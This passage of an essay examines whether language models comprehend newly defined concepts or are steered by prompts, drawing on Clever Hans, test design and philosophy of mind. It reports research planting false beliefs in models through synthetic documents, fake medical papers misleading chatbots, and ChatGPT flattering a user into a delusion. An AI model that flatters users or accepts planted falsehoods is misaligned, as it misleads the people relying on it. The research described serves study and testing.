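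How often a model pushes back also depends on its set-up. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that starts from accepted evolutionary biology and ends in unsupported ethnic nationalism. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts on its website, but rated the claim 25 out of 100 every time through the API. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same claim an average rating of 75 through the API, while 13 of its 15 ratings on the web were zero. Scarso and colleagues attribute such differences to system prompts, safety layers and other choices that users cannot see. Prompts, including hidden ones, can therefore steer a model toward rejecting a claim as well as accepting it.

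### An invented saying and an invented disease

In April 2025 people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers above its search results, would explain any made-up saying. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, Google's answer was that you can't trick the same person twice. The programmer Simon Willison recounts on his blog that he invented "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", and Google's answer gave the meaning as a harmless person can't stop a large, destructive event.

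These are quite good readings. "Lick" can mean "defeat", and a person who met either saying in a novel might interpret it much the same way. Kyle Orland partially defended such answers in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained* (2025). *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes odd sentences that become meaningful in the right context from pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", which no context can make meaningful. The badger saying is one of the odd sentences. So the explanation may show some skill with metaphor, and the mistake was to present a guess as the established meaning of a real saying.

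Researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then presented it as real. Someone who told a chatbot in 2025 that their eyes were sore and itchy after too much screen time might have got bixonimania as a possible diagnosis, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

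The term "bixonimania" had meaning, since it came with symptoms and a supposed cause. A chatbot could understand what the

condition was meant to be and still be wrong about whether anyone has it. The failure was in checking, which the papers had made easy. A report quoted by Mind Matters lists some of the clues. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", the text stated that "this entire paper is made up", and the ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry, so no real eye disease would have it. A system that had connected the papers with the rest of what it knew would have had several reasons to doubt that the condition was real.

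### Theories that a user and a chatbot build together

Each of these tests consists of a question or two, but in a long conversation the user and the chatbot can develop an empty idea together until it looks like a theory. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian father who had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years. Over three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the future of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness, and he gave up the belief with the help of a second chatbot, Google's Gemini.

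The quality of the text must have made the theory harder to doubt. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole conversation. He knew that the discovery was not real, but he began to doubt his own expertise as he read, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*.

Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models, said that in long conversations chatbots can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurdity, Longreads reports. The Bayesian account of prompting suggests a reason. Suppose the odds that a conversation is about a great discovery rather than a mistake start at 1 to 1,000, and each exchange raises them by a tenth. The odds will be even after about 73 exchanges, although no single exchange changed them much. The chatbot's own praise is part of the context, so it helps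 raise the odds despite containing no new information about the mathematics.

If this is right, the simplest check is to start a new conversation that contains only the central claim, without the enthusiasm, which puts the odds back near their starting point. It is also better to ask whether a formula or term is real than to ask what it means, because models respond differently to these two questions in PhantomBench. Arena advises users not to take a confident, well-organised answer as a sign that their question was valid.

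Letting the chatbot search the web also helps in many cases, as Jung and Gonen noticed, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. Searching would not have helped with bixonimania, because it could find the fake papers. For a supposed mathematical discovery, a better check is to ask for a result that the theory predicts and existing mathematics does not, and to have someone outside the conversation verify it.

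A second chatbot can be useful even if it isn't especially good at detecting nonsense. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, clearly pushed back on only 20% of the questions in BullshitBench. It may have helped Brooks mainly because it had not taken part in his three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT.

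## How can a test separate steering from comprehension?

Questioners unknowingly supplied the answers to their own questions long before chatbots existed. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed able to read, do sums and work out the day of the week for a given date. He answered by tapping a hoof, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed in his abilities. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) describes the tests that showed Hans did not have them.

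Pfungst compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. When he showed Hans a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner had seen the card, but in only 8% of 49 tests if nobody else had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total.

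Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which made Hans start tapping. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads very slightly without noticing, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got the answer 14.

Even Hans's apparent signs of thought came from the timing of these movements. If the questioner's head moved slightly late, Hans pulled back a hoof he was already lowering, as if he had caught his own mistake. The cue may not always have come from the questioner. Hans got 4 of 14 dates right while his keeper, who knew the answers, stood nearby. He failed on more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out.

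Facilitated communication, in which a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing, led to a similar mistake about people. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?* recounts a 1993 test by Douglas Wheeler and colleagues of 12 people with autism and nine facilitators who firmly believed in the method. The researchers showed each pair pictures of everyday objects and asked the participant to type what they showed. In some trials, the participant and the facilitator unknowingly saw different pictures. In those trials, the only pictures named correctly were the ones the facilitators saw. The facilitators had been writing the messages without realising it.

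*Facilitated Communication*, a 2018 statement by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, calls the technique discredited. *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, which the American disability association AAIDD readopted in May 2026, also rejects it. A dissenting study, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, found traces of both the disabled person's and the facilitator's writing styles in such messages, but could not determine who had supplied the content. The same problem arises with language models, because a reply can be in the model's own style while its central idea comes from the prompt.

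People who try to teach a model a new concept usually know the concept already. They choose the wording, object to bad answers and stop when they get a good one. These choices can guide the model much as von Osten's head movements guided Hans. But a conversation with a model leaves a written record, so other people can look for the cues afterwards.

### Controls and what each one rules out

The person questioning the model should not know the concept, so that they cannot give it cues. One person can write the definition and the answers, and someone who has seen neither can ask the model the questions.

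An even better test gives the model and the questioner different information, as in the test with different pictures. For example, the model's prompt could define a gravity that weakens with the cube of distance, while the person asking the follow-up questions believes it weakens with the fourth power. If the model's answers move toward the fourth power, they are coming from the questioner. This design identifies the source of a wrong answer, which could have many causes if the questioner knew nothing.

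A model may also have known the concept already. Dou and colleagues checked for this in CL-bench by asking the same questions without the documents. Or a familiar concept may happen to give the right answer, which a test can avoid by using questions where the familiar concept and the new one give different answers, such as sums in base 9. It also helps to include a few questions where both give the same answer, because a model that gets those wrong has some problem unrelated to the new concept.

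Graders may reward fluent writing. To check for this, a tester can use an empty concept as a placebo. Its definition matches the real one in length and style but doesn't determine the answer to any question. The tester asks the same questions with each definition and doesn't tell the graders which one the model received. If the two sets of answers get similar grades, the grades are weak evidence of comprehension.

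Hints also need a placebo, an irrelevant hint of the same form, because a hint can help just by signalling that a puzzle has an unusual answer. If the model does equally well with the placebo, the meaning of the original hint made no difference, as with Webson and Pavlick's remark about bonito flakes. If it does much worse, as GPT-1900 did with irrelevant assumptions, it may have been relying on whatever the prompt suggested.

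In a single conversation, each answer a model gives becomes part of the context for the next. Ten consistent answers may then reflect only one piece of reasoning, or one lucky guess. Asking each question in a new session prevents this, as long as the prompt doesn't include earlier answers.

Testers can also fool themselves when they interpret results. Von Osten at first gave Hans blinders that were too small, so it was sometimes unclear whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans got 24% right in the 25 tests where he could not see the questioner, and 72% right in the 39 unclear tests. Von Osten counted the unclear tests as ones in which Hans could not see, which raises the success rate without sight to about 53%. Testers can rule out this kind of reinterpretation by fixing the criteria beforehand, including how to count unclear cases, as Zhang did for the invented physical worlds.

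If an LLM grades the answers, people need to check a random sample of its verdicts. The sample should include answers on which several LLM judges agree, since the judges may all make the same mistake. Even if people check 100 verdicts and find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Counting what a prompt gives away

A prompt can give away part of an answer without stating it. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. The number of bits that a hint provides toward the right answer is

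bits = log₂ [ p(answer | hint) / p(answer) ]

where p(answer) is the probability that a guesser would give the right answer without the hint, and p(answer | hint) is the probability with it.

In the four-by-four word grids from earlier, a question about a word's partner has 15 possible answers, so finding the right one takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits of information. If the example pairs rule out all but three words, they provide log₂ (15/3) ≈ 2.3 of those bits, and the model has to supply only the other 1.6.

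The same calculation shows how much information a list of candidates supplies. Suppose there were 64 assumptions in classical physics that someone might have questioned, all equally likely to be the mistaken one. Finding the mistaken one would take six bits. A prompt that lists three assumptions, including the right one, supplies 4.4 of those six bits.

Feedback and selection also provide information. Each reply of "no, try again" can provide up to one bit. Choosing the best of 100 attempts can provide up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, because the person or program choosing must be able to distinguish better answers from worse ones. Talkie's Python results benefited from this kind of selection.

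In practice, the probabilities have to come from real guessers. A tester can give people, or the model itself, everything in the prompt except the definition and measure how often they answer correctly. The result is only an estimate because it depends on who is guessing.

The count should cover only what someone could get from the examples, the hints and the wording of the question. It should leave out the definition, because in one sense a definition gives away everything that follows from it, and working out what follows is the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, a perfect reasoner who knew that gravity weakens with the cube of distance would need no further information about gravity to work out the length of a planet's year.

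### How deeply does a model hold a planted fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in language models and measured how much each one affected the model. The facts ranged from plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, to absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Each came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The researchers planted the facts in three ways, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B.

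- Prompting. Another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Editing. An algorithm changed the particular weights that link a subject to a fact, for example cake baking to a temperature.
- Training on documents. The researchers trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

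They then tested generality, robustness and internal representation.

Generality means the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get.

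Robustness means that the model keeps to the false fact under pressure. The researchers told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact was true. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

To test how the model represented the planted facts internally, they trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal state, then applied it to those facts.

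Prompting and document training both did well on generality, although the absurd facts had less effect on practical tasks. Under pressure, the prompted models often gave up the false facts, while those trained on documents kept all but the least plausible ones. Editing did poorly on nearly every measure.

The results for cubic gravity were mixed. After training on documents, the model used the cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

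The probe usually classified prompted facts as true, even though the prompted models often abandoned them when challenged, so it may have detected what was true according to the context rather than what the model would defend. Slocum and colleagues built a stricter probe, which searched for any consistent difference between false and true statements. For this they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model. The true facts were a control, because without them the probe could have succeeded just by recognising the style of the invented documents. The probe detected most of the false facts. After document training, however, it missed all those about events later than the model's original training data, and three of the five about earlier events.

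These tests measure belief, which is different from comprehension. A physicist can work out the consequences of cubic gravity while knowing it is false. A model that drops a prompted fact when told to answer from common sense is following instructions. In one control, researchers told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. This is a failure of belief, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the fact.

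A challenge that tests comprehension should leave the rule in place and dispute a conclusion drawn from it. For example, a tester could claim that under cubic gravity the year still grows with the distance to the power of three halves, and ask whether this is right. A model that understands the rule should reject the claim and be able to explain why.

The tests of generality don't need this change. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained some models on paraphrases of a single description and others on many kinds of documents. Both groups did about equally well on direct questions about the fact, but the models with more varied training did much better on indirect ones, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference.

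### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton later explained its path with a law of force that also applies to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions (about 20 billion tokens), each from a different simulated solar system. The model then predicted positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

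Their test relies on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the data. If the model was already using something like Newton's law to predict orbits, it should need only a few examples of forces to work out the rest. But when the researchers fine-tuned it on the forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

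They then fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula in each of five samples of the model's predictions, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance does not appear at all.

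The program could have been at fault, so Vafa and colleagues ran it on predictions from a much simpler method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The program found Newton's law in all five samples.

This comparison is not entirely fair. The simpler method received each planet's mass directly, while the transformer saw only positions. Very little about a planet's mass can be inferred from those, because the simulated planets are so light that their mass has almost no effect on their orbits. But two other results suggest that this was not the main problem. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest one on each planet was 1, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the bodies' movements. The program's formula for that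 model, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, was still wrong.

A likely explanation is that predicting the next position doesn't require forces. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on moves from the board game Othello. These models nearly always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones, so it had enough information to predict a move without having the whole board. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points to the orbit model's inductive biases as a reason it failed.

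The researchers also gave a small version of the force test to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without revealing that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law, so they probably knew it but failed to recognise that it applied. Newer models may do better.

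The same idea works for a concept introduced in a prompt. After defining cubic gravity, a tester could give the model a few values of a new quantity that depends on it, without mentioning the connection, and ask for the rest. Many formulas will fit a few values, but a model that has connected the concept with the new quantity should choose the formula that follows from cubic gravity.

### A worked example

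Suppose we want to know whether a model can understand an invented voting rule. In a "drevin vote", a proposal wins if more members support it than did at the previous vote. The model might instead apply majority rule, which is more familiar. The test has five steps.

1. Two people separately work out the answers from the definition, and we drop or repair any question on which they disagree. They would soon notice that a first vote has no previous vote, so we add that a first vote only sets the starting number.
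2. We write 100 questions that the definition settles directly, 100 that it leaves the model to work out, and 100 on which majority rule gives the same answer.
3. We create three groups of sessions. One group gets no definition, and another gets the empty definition that a vote is drevin "when its outcome carries the weight of the question". The third group gets the real definition. Every question goes into a new session, and nobody replies to the model's answer.
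4. Before running anything, we record the right answers, decide to count unclear replies as wrong, and choose which scores to compare.
5. A program grades the answers, which are all numbers or yes or no, and a person checks a sample.

A question with a settled answer could be whether a proposal wins if its support in a committee of ten rises from three to four. The answer is yes, although the proposal would lose under majority rule. In a question on which the two rules agree, support could rise from four to seven, and the proposal would win under both.

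The open questions need more thought. If all ten members supported a proposal last time, can it win the next vote? No, because its support cannot grow any further. If four members support it at the first vote, how many votes in a row can it then win? The answer is six, because its support must grow by at least one each time and cannot exceed ten. Could a supporter help the proposal by voting against it now? Yes, because that lowers the number of votes it has to beat next time.

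The table shows invented scores, as the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | No definition | Empty definition | Real definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the definition | 12 | 14 | 96 |
| Left open | 10 | 12 | 70 |
| Same answer under majority rule | 97 | 95 | 98 |

On the open questions, the real definition raises the score from 10% to 70%, a gain of 60 percentage points. With 100 questions per group, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true gain is probably between 49 and 71 points. The empty definition adds only two points, so the gain must come from what the real definition means. This would be good evidence that the model can work with the rule.

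The gain on settled questions is larger, at 96 − 12 = 84 points. The 24-point difference between the gains could mean that the model partly depends on the definition covering the case directly. But the open questions may also be harder. Giving the same questions to people would help show which explanation is right.

Other results would lead to different conclusions.

- If the model scored 96 on settled questions but only 12 on open ones, it could compare two numbers as the definition describes and do little more. The prompt would have done most of the work.
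- If it scored about 12 on both, and its wrong answers were the ones that majority rule gives, the familiar concept would have leaked back in.
- If it scored 70 on open questions with the real definition and 68 with the empty one, it might only have guessed that a vote with a strange name doesn't work in the normal way. On a yes-or-no question, giving the opposite of the usual answer would then be enough. Questions with numerical answers are harder to get right like this.
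- If it got only half the questions right even where the two rules agree, something else would be wrong, such as the format.

We could also change "more" to "fewer" in the definition. A proposal that starts with four supporters could then win four votes in a row, as its support fell to three, two, one and zero. The person asking follow-up questions could still have the original version, as in the test with different pictures. A model that answers "six" would be following the questioner or repeating an earlier pattern, not using the definition in its prompt.

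Even a perfect score would show only that the model can handle a new combination of familiar ideas, not an idea with a new structure.

### When a failure means something else

A test can also miss real comprehension. Pfungst had to consider whether Hans answered wrongly because the blinders upset or distracted him. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

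Tests of language models need the same kind of comparison. A model may fail a question about a new concept because the question follows a 50-page document or requires a strict answer format. The tester can keep the length and format the same and ask about a familiar concept instead. If the model fails again, the new concept is probably not the problem. The tester can also ask about the new concept in a short prompt with no format requirements.

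An ambiguous rule causes a different type of error, because a model can reason correctly from an interpretation the tester did not intend. The marble's orbit in Decay World may be an example. Two people working out the answers separately before the test will catch some of these cases. Afterwards, the tester can ask the model in a new session what it takes the rule to mean, or read the reasoning in its answer. If the model's interpretation is reasonable but unintended, the tester should rewrite the question or leave it out, however the model scored.

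Wrong answers often show what went wrong, so testers should publish them along with the scores. In tests of facilitated communication, people typed the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Supporters objected that people with autism can have trouble finding words under pressure, but that might explain a blank or random answer, not the name of the facilitator's picture. Similarly, if a model keeps giving the answers that follow from majority rule, the old concept is probably interfering. If its errors follow no pattern, confusion about the format or the question is more likely.

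### Asking authors to explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now uses explanation to test human understanding. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or its field. The 2027 conference therefore requires each paper to have a video in which an author explains it.

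STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human, but allows them to use AI if they disclose any substantial use. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to help prepare the slides, but a visible human author must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

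This check probably suits people better than models. A person would struggle to talk coherently for half an hour about a proof they don't understand, and bluffing from a memorised script takes considerable effort. A model can produce an equally long explanation with almost no effort, and it may misunderstand the subject in ways no person would, so the reasoning behind keystone questions doesn't apply to it.

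Even for people, a recording is a flawed test of comprehension, because an author can rehearse a script written by AI and nobody can interrupt with a question. A reviewer could learn more by asking which step of the proof would fail without a particular assumption, provided the paper doesn't already give the answer. The same question would be a useful test for a model.

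## Is passing such tests the same as understanding?

People would fail the drevin-vote test on many of the words they use. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and knew only that both were large deciduous trees. Yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Putnam explained this by saying that speakers divide up the work of language. A few people can identify elms, and everyone else's use of the word relies on theirs.

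In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge describes a man who has had arthritis in his joints for years and knows a good deal about it. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge argues that the man had a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about some private concept, because otherwise he would have had nothing to correct.

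Mandelkern and Linzen apply similar reasoning to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). A model's word "elm" may refer to elms because the model learned the word from people who use it to refer to elms. But referring to something takes very little comprehension. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he could not tell them from beeches and would have scored about 50% on a test of sorting the two.

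Deference also works differently for concepts introduced in a prompt, because the only expert on a "dralk" is the person who defined it, and a model can rely on that definition. There is no expert on the "tonal depth" of a contract for the model to defer to.

### Could steering be a first stage of learning?

Children sometimes learn words long before they learn what the words mean. Two-year-olds can often recite "one, two, three, four" much as they would a nursery rhyme. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey describes how such children at first give one toy when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later they learn "two", and then "three". Usually between the ages of three and four, they work out that counting gives the right answer for every number they can recite.

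Carey calls the memorised list a placeholder. Its words have an order before they have meanings, and the child learns the meanings by noticing that the next word on the list stands for one more object. Children may take longer to do this than her account suggests. Davidson, Eng and Barner, in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (2012), found that many children who could count out toys correctly still could not say whether a box of five had six or seven after someone added one.

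A prompt can give a model a placeholder in seconds. A model that writes "cubic gravity" in the right places but can't yet work out the length of a year is roughly like the child who can recite numbers. The comparison also explains why only some placeholders are useful. Number words come in the same order as the numbers, so the child has something to discover. "Tonal depth" has no such structure, so practice could never give it meaning.

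A child's brain changes over those months, but a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so any filling in has to happen in the context. This sometimes happens. Solved problems in the prompt led models to make more use of the hidden word grids, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and kept them in its notes. Steering can therefore be a first stage of learning within one conversation, but what the model learns lasts only if software carries the notes over or a developer trains the model on what it worked out.

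### Three arguments that behaviour is not enough

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story in Chinese and questions about it. Searle knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He was responding to programs that could answer questions a story left open. For example, if a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program would answer "no" when asked whether he ate it. Searle argued that he could do the same without understanding a word, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

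The usual reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But he could then give a good answer when asked in Chinese what a hamburger is, even though he couldn't answer a question in English about the same symbols. His failure to answer in English doesn't obviously settle whether anything in his head understands Chinese.

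Unfamiliar concepts strengthen this reply. Suppose someone passes in the definition of a drevin vote in Chinese, followed by the open questions. Whoever wrote the rule book had never heard of drevin votes, so the rules can't contain the answers. A person following them must be able to derive what follows from a new definition, which makes it harder to say that all the understanding was in the author's head. Searle could still insist that this is only more symbol manipulation. But his argument applies to every program and every concept, including familiar ones like teaspoons, so it can't help anyone tell a steered model from one that comprehends.

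Ned Block's machine, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is simpler. Its builders have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine replies by looking up the conversation so far and giving the next line. It would pass any test of that length without doing any thinking. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

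This seems logically right, but no real system could be such a machine. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, the list would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real model can store answers only to questions resembling those in its training. Tests of unfamiliar concepts exclude such questions by design, but they can't exclude a collection of shortcuts, such as giving the opposite of the usual answer whenever a rule has a strange name.

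Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) differs from the other two because it predicts a failure. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it.

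Current models give sensible advice about bears, but they have read far more about bears than the octopus could have overheard. Piantadosi and Hill give a better reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can convey. How much text can convey depends on the concept. A drevin vote consists entirely of relations between numbers of supporters, so a model doesn't need to have seen a committee to understand it, but text would convey less of the taste of an invented fruit.

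### Can the mechanism decide?

If Block is right that the process matters, one could look inside the model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding.

- Conceptual understanding. The model has one internal feature, a direction in its representations, that unites many descriptions of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures.
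- State-of-the-world understanding. The model links features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding. The model replaces many memorised facts with a compact circuit that produces them.

A small network studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) illustrates the top tier. It had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 113², or 12,769, such sums, and the researchers trained it on 30% of them. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. Much later in training it began to get the rest right as well. By then it was treating each number as an angle on a circle and combining the angles with a rule from trigonometry:

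cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, and *w* sets how far around the circle each step goes. It works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

Finding a feature is weaker evidence of understanding than finding a circuit, because the feature might only correlate with the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz therefore want the feature to play a causal role. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This steering showed that the feature plays a causal role, but it also produced a false statement, so a feature can control a model's output without the model using it sensibly.

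Some philosophers would say that the feature misfired. On their view, training selected the feature to represent the bridge, so using it for anything else is an error, just as misapplying a concept is. This view is hard to apply to concepts that first appear in a prompt, since training never selected anything to represent a grid of apples and sand. Ruth Millikan's work on biological functions suggests an answer. A chameleon's skin can match a background that no chameleon has met before, and doing so is still the skin's function, because evolution selected the general mechanism. Training may likewise have selected a general mechanism for tracking new structures in text. Some representations are inert, so researchers have to test whether the representation of a particular grid comes from such a mechanism.

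The tools are also unreliable. Researchers found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal representations into separate features. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that such features may not hold up on new text or may be statistical artefacts. They also stress that sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts coexist in the same model, so it matters which one handles a given task. Even if researchers found a circuit for cubic gravity, the model might not use it on the next question.

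The adding network needed long training to form its circuit, but a prompt doesn't train the model. When a prompt introduces an unfamiliar concept, such as a new rule, the model has to combine mechanisms it already has. Researchers know much less about how to recognise such a combination than about how to recognise a circuit formed in training.

### Understanding as nothing beyond the abilities

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treated understanding as part of knowing how to do things. On a view like his, someone who can do everything on Hills's list in enough different cases understands, and there is no further fact about whether they *really* understand. Understanding then comes in degrees, so a model that answers 70 of the 100 open questions about drevin votes grasps the rule better than one that answers 40.

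Block's machine is the obvious problem for equating understanding with abilities, since it seems to have all the abilities and no understanding. A defender of this view can reply that the machine lacks the general ability, because it fails in any conversation longer than those on its list. Block could answer that a human life is finite too. It may be better to admit that the machine is a counterexample and point out that nothing like it will ever exist.

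Even in people, the feeling that something has clicked is a poor guide to whether they understand it. This weakens another objection, that abilities leave out what understanding feels like. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked.

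In practice the two views rarely disagree, because knowing the mechanism helps to predict how a network will answer questions that a test left out. If the adding network only stored a table of the sums it had seen, it would fail on the other 70%, but if it adds angles, it should get them right. Someone who thinks understanding is just ability has as much reason to care about this difference as someone who thinks it is a matter of mechanism.

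### A proof that no person had

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which for the cube is three. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was the weaker claim that some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions always limits the diameter.

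In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still described this as the central open problem in its area. On 24 November, OpenAI published a disproof by one of its internal models. The model constructed families of polytopes whose diameters eventually outgrow every fixed power of the number of sides, even if a single step can cross a whole low-dimensional face. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, confirmed the disproof.

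Kalai (2026) wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he was especially happy about the result. He had led an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called what the model proved remarkably strong. She wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate. She relies on Lean a little as Putnam relies on experts about elms, but Lean is a proof-checking program, and nobody would say it understands polytopes.

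Stored answers can't explain the disproof, because none existed. Huiberts recalls that researchers disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. Fluency can't explain it either, since Lean's checks don't depend on how well a proof is written. Trial and error with Lean as the judge is a more serious possibility, but Lean checks only whether a step is legal, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. If a proof took 1,000 steps with ten legal choices at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ paths to search, so something had to pick out the promising ones. Being able to do that is a large part of what people mean by understanding a piece of mathematics.

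It is less clear how much of the result to credit to the model. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how far its researchers steered the result. Nobody had the answer, so nobody could have given it away as von Osten did. But someone could have suggested the type of construction, and a Lean certificate does not record where an idea came from.

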